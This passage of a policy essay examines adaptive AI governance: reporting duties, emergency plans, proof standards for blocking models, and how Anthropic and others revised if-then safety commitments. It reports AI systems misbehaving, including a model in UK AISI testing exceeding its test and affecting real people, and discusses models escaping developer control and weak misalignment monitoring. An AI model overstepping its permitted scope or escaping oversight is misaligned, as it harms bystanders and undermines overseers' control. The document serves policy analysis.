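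The third premise is that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. This gives opponents of regulation a reason to support preparation, because a government that knows nothing about AI may regulate it harshly and badly once it feels forced to act. The June order is good evidence for this premise, because the administration had revoked its predecessor's AI order but still stopped two models.

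The fourth premise is that capacity takes years to build, so society cannot wait until transformative AI exists. The case for acting now depends mainly on this premise, but the premise can also undermine the strategy. If capacity takes three years to build and dangerous systems arrive in two, a government will also need interim restrictions or some way to slow development. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being sufficient if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Anyone who expects those conditions soon has a reason to want stricter rules now, even if they accept all four premises.

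### The measures

The table shows the main measures and the gaps that Winter and Bullock see in current law and practice.

| Measure | What it makes possible | Current gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Officials see test results and security arrangements before a crisis. | The US has no federal reporting rule. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can warn officials about a danger even if nobody has broken a law. | California's new AI law protects only staff who work on catastrophic risks. |
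| Updatable definitions | Rules keep covering the most capable models. | Legislators often fix a threshold in the law itself. |
| Testing capacity | Officials can check what developers claim. | The US testing body lacks a basis in statute and enough money. |
| Security of model weights | A developer can still delay a dangerous model. | Detailed security standards do not exist. |

Whistleblower protection matters because AI is largely unregulated. A developer could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview without warning anyone. Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of violations, so an employee who reported the plan would probably not have been protected. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety or national security.

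California's SB 1047 shows why definitions need to be updatable. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner. However, updatable definitions give businesses less certainty. Small companies probably wanted the $100 million figure because it assured them that the law would never apply to them.

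Winter and Bullock also oppose broad federal laws that stop states from regulating AI before Congress has decided what should replace the states' rules. Congress passes so few laws that it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or fill the gap. The ban would therefore be a form of lock-in, which is easy to overlook because it requires no government spending.

These measures prepare a response but don't specify when to use it. Winter and Bullock mention if-then rules as one way to make regulation flexible, but they set no trigger values and leave the decision to "the appropriate authorities". A government that adopted every measure would have most of what an adaptive plan needs, but no commitment to act.

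### Objections to building capacity first

One worry is that the strategy suits the AI industry, because companies would face light duties now and put off the strict ones, perhaps indefinitely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, featured the essay favourably in his newsletter, calling it a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway and keep campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) concedes that the strategy does not go far enough for them, but argues that it would still be better than the status quo.

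That reply depends on a light law making a stricter one easier to pass later. There is a serious possibility that legislators will instead treat the light law as final, because Congress may legislate on AI only once in several years. A supporter of strict rules should therefore examine what a capacity-building bill forbids as well as what it creates.

Winter and Bullock partly acknowledge that a lack of political will is a weakness of their approach. Almost everyone says they favour more testing of AI models, yet the main Senate proposal for a federal testing programme never had a serious chance of passing. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty banning advanced AI or a moratorium on data centres is even less realistic. That is true, but it doesn't create the political will to hire testers. Trahan's support for the FRONTIER Act suggests that legislators often become willing to act as the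 danger arrives, when little time is left to build anything. Officials can prepare by drafting legislation in advance, which needs no majority, so that at least the text is ready when legislators want it.

A harder objection to answer is that a government with more capacity to control AI may use that capacity too early, or against its opponents. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal court ruled in August that this was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The company had insisted on safeguards that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

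Winter and Bullock had already discussed that dispute in April. They noted that the measures that looked like abuse were the same ones a government might need in a real emergency, so they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They rely instead on oversight by elected officials, and on measures such as safety testing that protect the public without making it much easier to threaten anyone. They also suggest limiting officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. By contrast, an earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have given a new agency emergency powers over imminent AI threats, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB*.

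Without emergency powers specific to AI, the government can still use older powers, as it did in June with export controls. A power written for AI, with a stated purpose and a quick appeal to a court, might be safer than an old one that officials stretch to cover AI.

Finally, Winter and Bullock may understate the drawbacks. They call the burden on companies negligible, though they accept that audits are heavier than reports, that badly designed reporting could become onerous, and that whistleblower rules could help employees leave with trade secrets. They argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money and political capital, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure. This may be right about money, since a few hundred evaluators cost little compared with the possible damage. The argument fails for political capital, because a minister who uses it all on a reporting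 law may have none left to secure a power to stop dangerous models. It also gives no way to rank the measures, because nearly all of them pass the test.

### Emergency plans and rehearsals

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed emergency plans with triggers. They examined three scenarios: a developer loses control of an AI system that speeds up AI research, a foreign government steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around the safeguards of a freely downloadable model to make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether the US government would detect the threat, pass the information to the right people and respond in time.

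They found gaps at every stage. At the time, developers had to report the results of safety tests, but not a dangerous ability noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why a model's skill at AI research was a security problem. They proposed regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, government inspectors inside the companies, a hotline with trained staff, and written plans with flowcharts and contact details. Regular drills would show whether the plans worked. They suggested that "red-lines" or "triggers" could activate the plans, but did not propose values for them.

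For loss of control, Wasil and colleagues set out steps for the first 48 hours: halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Each step depends on earlier work, because officials need the power to order a halt and must know where the weights are. In the other two situations, Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can undo the release or theft of a model's weights. A trigger based on misuse would then come too late however well officials had rehearsed, so the trigger would have to be an earlier event, such as a test result before release.

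RAND has been running exercises on how decision-makers would cope with crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When it published its first report on the series, it had held 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. According to RAND's Rich Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 hours playing, which works out to about thirteen people per session.

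In a scenario that RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for support. Even experienced policymakers struggled without a credible way to check the company's claim, an established way to work with AI developers, quick analysis of the threats, or the ability to act at short notice.

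*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another ten exercises, with 119 participants, who were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers. Two groups of officials could therefore recommend opposite responses to the same outbreak. Shenk and colleagues propose playbooks for these questions, which would let officials do much of the debating before an outbreak.

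The exercises are good evidence of what participants thought they lacked, but weaker evidence of how much preparation would help. RAND could measure the effect of preparation by giving half the groups a playbook and comparing how long groups took and what they missed with and without it.

### How much proof a government needs

A government with the staff, information and plan it needs may still act too late because the law requires too much proof. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay AI models that pose catastrophic risks. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from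 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

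Requiring a risk to be "imminent" limits how long the response can take. Suppose a judge accepts a risk as imminent only when the harm is at most two weeks away. If the evaluator takes the full 72 hours, the department needs ten days to prepare its case and the judge takes a week, the order comes after twenty days, six days too late. The department cannot fix this by starting earlier, because it could not yet prove that the harm was imminent.

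Raising a standard of proof, like raising a trigger value, prevents false alarms but causes more misses. If a two-week block would cost $50 million and prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of that damage is above 5%. A court that required the damage to be more likely than not would refuse the order even if the chance were 50%.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the company's draft bill. Cimino said that courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, but that a power to halt models also needs protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the power "never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz replied that workplace law lets the government get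 a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants courts to be able to block an AI model in the same way, before hearing the company's arguments, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

These positions are closer than the dispute suggests. A law could let the department block a model for fourteen days on reasonable suspicion, with the order ending automatically unless a court confirmed it on stronger evidence. The automatic end would protect developers from an official with a grudge, and it is reasonable for Anthropic to want that protection after the August ruling. The June restrictions, by contrast, lasted eighteen days and ended when the government chose.

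The draft would also be hard to correct. Hashim points out that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With many state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Bullock criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators because they would compete to offer developers the least demanding audits, and the government would rely on those audits for its warning. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. Cimino also said that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers, so officials who found the court route too slow could use the same blunt measure they used in June.

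### The fixed actions inside an adaptive plan

A government needs evaluators and developer reports to read a signpost, so it must hire the evaluators and require the reports beforehand. It has to justify both as it would any fixed robust action. The Centre for Future Generations did this when it put expert hiring in its portfolio. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reason similarly about national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient whatever course the technology takes, partly to keep more options open.

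A fair comparison of the two approaches should credit the adaptive plan only with what its triggers and conditional powers add, and should count their drawbacks against it, including false alarms and the risk of abuse. If a government would hire evaluators under a fixed policy anyway, their value does not count in favour of the adaptive plan.

Some kinds of capacity are more robust than others. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress levels off, which would waste some money and do little harm. However, AI scenarios usually cover different paths for the technology and only well-meaning governments. A government that wants to punish its critics could do little harm with a team of evaluators, but it could use a power to block models against those critics. Hiring staff, requiring reports and securing model weights are therefore good fixed actions.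 A power to block models is better made conditional, with a trigger, an expiry date and a judge who can cancel it.

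## Whether the promised response is carried out

Even when a trigger works and the staff and legal powers needed to respond are in place, the people who promised a response may decide against it. AI companies have faced that decision several times. Anthropic has the longest record because it adopted its if-then policy in September 2023, months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

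Suppose a company promises in 2023 that it will pause for six months if a future model is dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The promise may help the company straight away, because safety researchers want to work there and legislators see less need for a law. Three years later, such a model exists. The company has already had most of the benefit of promising, but if it pauses now, it will lose sales and some of its staff will leave for competitors.

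The pause would also achieve less if a rival is about to release a similar model, because much of the harm will happen anyway. The company's managers may sincerely believe this, but skipping the pause also saves them money, so outsiders can't easily tell how seriously to take the claim.

Managers who weigh all this will keep the promise if:

harm the pause would prevent × share that rivals would not cause anyway + chance that outsiders notice a breach × penalty > cost of the pause

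Suppose, using invented figures, that the pause would cost $5 billion and the managers estimate that such a model would cause $8 billion in harm. They expect rivals to cause half of that harm anyway, so the pause would prevent only $4 billion, which is $1 billion less than it costs. They will keep the promise only if they expect the fines, lost customers or resignations from breaking it to cost them more than this $1 billion difference. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of noticing the breach, the penalty for a noticed breach has to exceed $4 billion.

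Painter (2025), who advised companies on their policies as METR's policy director, reported in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that as companies came closer to needing stronger security, they asked more often whether it was commercially viable. Someone told him that a start-up of about thirty people might have to stop its research and move the whole team to security.

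Painter also saw that once executives realise missing safeguards could hold up their next model, they hire more people to work on safety and security, long before any pause. A promise can therefore do some good even if the company would eventually break it.

### Four ways to avoid a response

A company can avoid carrying out a promised response without openly refusing to. The table uses a made-up promise to pause once AI doubles the pace of a company's research.

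| Failure | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger is reinterpreted** | It keeps the wording but reads it more narrowly. | It decides that "research" excludes programming. |
| **The threshold is moved** | It changes the value. | It replaces "doubles" with "triples". |
| **The evidence is called inconclusive** | It accepts the rule but says nobody can tell whether the model has reached the threshold. | It estimates a factor of 1.9 and orders another study. |
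| **The response is weakened** | It accepts that the model has reached the threshold but does less than it promised. | It publishes a report instead of pausing. |

Each of these can have an honest reason, and some are easier for outsiders to spot than others. Anyone can find a moved threshold by comparing two versions of a policy, but judging whether evidence is inconclusive requires access to it.

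### Anthropic's first promises

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the most demanding levels, ASL-4 and above, mostly blank. It expected the highest levels to be difficult or impossible for one company to reach alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

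Anthropic's 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation, and it added a new threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. Painter had likewise come to worry more about automated AI research, because if AI systems can improve themselves, nobody can confidently say what they will be unable to do.

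In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six because frequent testing was taking up its evaluators' time. That change is harder to defend when capabilities grow quickly, though a large increase in training computation would still trigger an earlier evaluation.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its most capable models, although the evidence of risk was inconclusive. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared before such studies finished. The activation is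 the best example of Anthropic keeping an if-then promise, although by its own account the cost was reasonable.

Anthropic did not keep the promise perfectly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that one classifier safeguard had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Nobody seems to have decided to weaken the response, so this lapse fits none of the four failures. To find it, someone had to check whether the safeguard was running, since reading the policy would not have revealed it.

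### Dropping the pause

On 24 February 2026, in version 3 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" the commitment and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had acted slowly on safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have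 defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

The last reason explains why Anthropic might fail to build the safeguards, but the pause was meant for exactly that situation. Even if the safeguards are impossible to build, the company can still keep its promise by stopping. Ambiguous tests don't justify dropping the pause either, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. The argument for version 3 therefore rests almost entirely on the fear that careless rivals will set the pace, and Anthropic adds that developers who stop alone will lose their ability to do safety research.

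That may be true, but Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had to pause. This was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, and it gave governments and customers time to adjust. But anyone who was worried about rivals pressing ahead, and had relied on the promise to hold in that case, can no longer do so.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade itself on them, and publish a risk report every three to six months. It describes the goals as public but not binding. It also kept a duty to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors.

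### The argument over version 3

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

The criticism grew in the autumn. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than a thousand signatures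 within a week. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, so the statement is better evidence that people distrust Anthropic than that they think it should have kept the pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar criticism in October from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to conflict with its warnings, including version 3 of its policy. In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. He also wrote that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is "at the frontier".

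The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. The argument about the frontier is more troubling for anyone relying on a pause, because it gives the company a safety reason to avoid any pause that would make it lose its lead. Even managers who cared nothing for profit could break the promise because they accepted that argument.

In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). A company that wants everyone to slow down but refuses to go first would behave the same way, though critics saw hypocrisy. A promise to slow down is supposed to solve this problem, but if it depends on what rivals do, it works only if they make one too.

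### Decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's closest comparable decision was to tighten controls on its Astra model in August 2026. It acted on inconclusive evidence, as Anthropic had in May 2025, but it was also rewriting the framework that set the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the response led to better rules or ones that are easier to meet until they can compare the old and new versions of the framework.

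OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported slowing down when no capability threshold required it. After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, each said it had slowed its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes this but warns that such claims are hard to check, because companies rarely state their risks in a form that anyone could verify or falsify. To check a company's claim that it slowed down "to improve safety", an auditor needs to know how fast it had planned to go.

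Google DeepMind has had fewer occasions to keep or break a promise about automated AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both relevant capability levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one by late 2027.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, a jump in capability led Anthropic to restrict a model's release. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a state intelligence service. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests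 to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up sales to give defenders this two-month head start. The danger was also at least partly real. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

However, no if-then commitment required the restricted release, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. This supports Amodei's case for flexibility, since the company responded well to a danger its policy had not covered. But Anthropic could also have released the model to everyone without breaking that policy.

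The release also didn't test whether Anthropic would hold back in a close race. If rivals kept to the trend, they were around seven months behind, so Anthropic could have delayed two months and kept most of its lead. If a rival had been two weeks behind, the same delay would have put Anthropic in second place.

The safeguards on Fable 5 mainly address what users ask for, but a model can also cause harm that no user requested. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with those safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A plan that restricts access to prevent misuse would still need a separate response to such behaviour.

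### What outside reviewers found

Version 3 added outside review to the policy but required it only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version. METR began reviewing the reports before the policy required it.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but disagreed that the report adequately supported it. The models had nearly saturated Anthropic's tests, and the company based its decision that they were below the threshold mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own staff. Those staff knew the work better than any outsider, but they had reasons to hope the threshold was still some way off.

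In October, METR reviewed the part of the August report about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

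Low risk that depends on models' limited ability is a weak basis for a plan that has to work later, because models improve. Painter had warned in early 2025 that arguments from inability were getting harder to make. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers had taken on the work before Anthropic announced, on 15 October, that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The terms of that access let Anthropic redact the staff's reports but not veto them.

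That access soon revealed a dispute about a trigger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled, and its duties to delay apply only to models past that threshold. The public version of the August report stated that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the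 early-warning threshold.

"Not yet" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speed-up from a doubling, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling can choose when to declare the threshold reached. In May 2025, Anthropic had treated "we can't rule it out" as enough to act. By that standard, a speed-up that was plausibly more than twofold should have counted as reaching the threshold.

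### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some advocates of a pause argue that AI developers have already passed the thresholds that careful people would once have set. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, in which developers act as though they had made their promises several years ago. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' goals. AI systems have since done this or come close to it. On this view, developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly met the condition, and wait until safety researchers agree on a remedy and the developers have put it in place.

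The argument is a useful check on gradual changes in standards. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem ordinary after they have seen several milder versions, and no single model release seems like the right time to stop.

The main reply is that people revise thresholds because they learn, which is the purpose of an adaptive plan. Early thresholds were guesses about systems that nobody had seen. For example, Anthropic later judged that its 2023 threshold for self-copying models would have required stronger safeguards too soon. Defenders of if-then commitments add that a pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and would have kept researchers from studying more capable models.

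Another difficulty is that nobody made the 2020 promise in 2020. People are choosing its threshold today, knowing which ones AI systems have passed, just as a company that rewrites its policy knows which ones it would like to avoid. Promises that companies wrote down at the time are much better evidence, because the companies did not yet know the results. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change thresholds once they cross them, and argues that they should honour a threshold even when crossing it no longer seems to matter. That would sometimes mean an unnecessary response, but it would make the next promise easier to believe.

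### Telling revision from retreat

The best way to judge whether a company has legitimately revised a rule or retreated from it is to look at the reason for the change. The change is a legitimate revision if the company has learned something about the danger or how to measure it, and a retreat if it has mainly learned that the response would be expensive. But companies can always find a respectable reason, so outsiders should also ask what the old rule would have required for the company's current models and what now protects people from the same harm.

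| Change at Anthropic | What it had learned | What the old rule required at the time | What protection remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint | The original level of ability did not justify ASL-3 | ASL-3 for any model that reached the threshold | More testing, and a new threshold for AI research |
| February 2026: the unilateral pause ends | Rivals and governments might not cooperate, and tests were ambiguous | No pause yet | Public goals, risk reports, and a duty to delay in two situations |
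| July 2026: the threshold for AI research is clarified | AI can speed up research while overall progress stays level | Disputed, because the models were close to the threshold | The same threshold with a narrower meaning |

The 2024 change looks like a revision, because Anthropic gave a reason related to the danger and replaced the old threshold with one that other specialists also considered more important. Anthropic announced the end of the pause openly and argued for it seriously, but it was still a retreat because the company had not found that the models were any less dangerous.

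The July change is harder to classify. Anthropic had a valid point about what the threshold should measure, but it made the change when its models were close to the threshold. It could largely resolve the question by applying both wordings to the same evidence and publishing the results. If the models were below the threshold under both wordings, the timing did no harm.

The same idea would work as a standing rule. A company could tighten its thresholds immediately, but a looser threshold would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. An outside reviewer would first report what the old threshold required of existing models. If the old threshold was too strict, the company would have to carry out one unnecessary response, but it could not avoid a response by rewriting the rule after seeing the test results.

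The size of the response also affects how honestly people judge whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold for significantly helping people who seek chemical or biological weapons, according to the investor site Webull. It had little reason to resist that conclusion, because the policy requires stronger protections in response. If crossing the threshold had meant withdrawing its best model, its staff would have looked much harder for reasons to doubt the evidence. People may therefore judge triggers more honestly under a plan with several moderate responses than under one with a single drastic response.

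### Making the promise harder to break

A law could change the company's calculation in two ways, by penalising a breach and by holding rivals to the same rule. If every developer in the earlier example had to pause, rivals would no longer cause half of the harm. The pause would then prevent the full $8 billion of harm at a cost of $5 billion, so the company would have a reason to comply even without a fine.

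A law that only enforces commitments that companies write for themselves is much weaker. Anthropic meets the existing requirements to publish a safety framework partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin called this a weaker alternative to the main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei also defended it as necessary for flexibility. Any company's lawyers would probably advise against putting ambitious promises in a document that a court can enforce. Legislators who want a particular response therefore have to write it into the law.

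Outside assessors make it more likely that someone notices a breach. In the example, raising that chance from one in four to three in four would cut the necessary penalty from $4 billion to about $1.3 billion. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot fill this role because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. Gyges contrasts this with the rules for accountants, who could not audit a company run by people they had lived with or dated.

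METR answered part of this criticism in its later reviews by publicly contradicting Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can report that a company has missed a trigger but can't make it respond. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a developer, unlike a bank, can ask them to leave. A law that gave assessors a right of access, and let someone other than the developer choose and pay them, would deal with most of the problem.

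Publication is less burdensome, but the dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how much a summary can leave out. Companies should publish the estimate, its range and the value at which they would act, even if they withhold the underlying data. Anthropic already lets METR disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material, so readers who can't check the evidence can at least learn when they are relying on METR's judgement.

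Reciprocal promises deal with rivals directly, because each company agrees to stop if the others do. Anthropic's commitments to delay are a one-sided version of this. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Vague thresholds are a serious obstacle to carrying out a promised response. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know where the threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about whether a model has "doubled" the pace of research face much the same problem. A reciprocal pause would be easier to start if its trigger were something every company can observe, such as a date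 or an amount of computing power used in training, even though these are cruder measures of danger.

A company that continues because others have not stopped should still have obligations to the public. Painter describes an early proposal in which such a company would have to tell the authorities that the risk was now intolerably high, call for government intervention, and be open with its staff and the public. This would make it more awkward to use rivals as an excuse, since the company would have to announce that its own industry was dangerous.

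Companies also need a way to learn what their rivals are doing without exchanging secrets. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An assessor with access to all four companies could tell each one whether the others had reached an agreed threshold and begun the agreed response. That would give Anthropic the evidence about competitors that its duties to delay depend on.

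## When waiting for a signal is better than acting now

Even a government that always keeps its promises can do worse by waiting for a trigger than by acting at once. Waiting helps only if the government learns something that would change its decision while it can still prevent most of the harm. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and some have recently applied it to AI.

### The value of choosing later

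In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, examined irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. They showed that if better information is coming, a comparison of average costs and benefits makes the irreversible choice look better than it is, because it leaves out option value, the gain from being able to choose after learning more.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model so that anyone can download it. In this invented example, publishing does 10 worth of good if the model is harmless and 30 worth of harm if criminals can use it for serious attacks, which experts think is 20% likely. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is harmless, and the delay would only reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, the developer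 could wait and publish only a harmless model. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is 5.2 more than publishing now.

The gain from waiting depends entirely on how well the tests can distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. If they could not tell them apart, publishing a year later would be worth only 1.2, and the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal (2004) that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The decision-maker also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a meaningful choice to make at that point. A government with a dormant licensing law has the right to act later, but one that only intends to legislate if things go badly does not. Losses are not limited if a model could cause a catastrophe while the government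 waits.

The study also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. Both let a firm decide later, but the firm learns about its own use of AI only if it pays for a pilot. A government that hires evaluators is similarly paying to learn before it decides.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, which is a reason to restrict AI early. But laws are also hard to undo. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Winter and Bullock describe the resulting dilemma, in which a government may lock in badly designed rules if it acts too early or lose the ability to govern the technology if it acts too late.

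Legislators can make a law easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, but they have no similar way to make the release of a model reversible. This favours early action when the rule is temporary and the possible harm is permanent. The argument is weaker for a rule that would stop hospitals from using a good diagnostic system, because patients the system could have saved may die before the rule expires.

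### Comparing policies in a fast and a slow world

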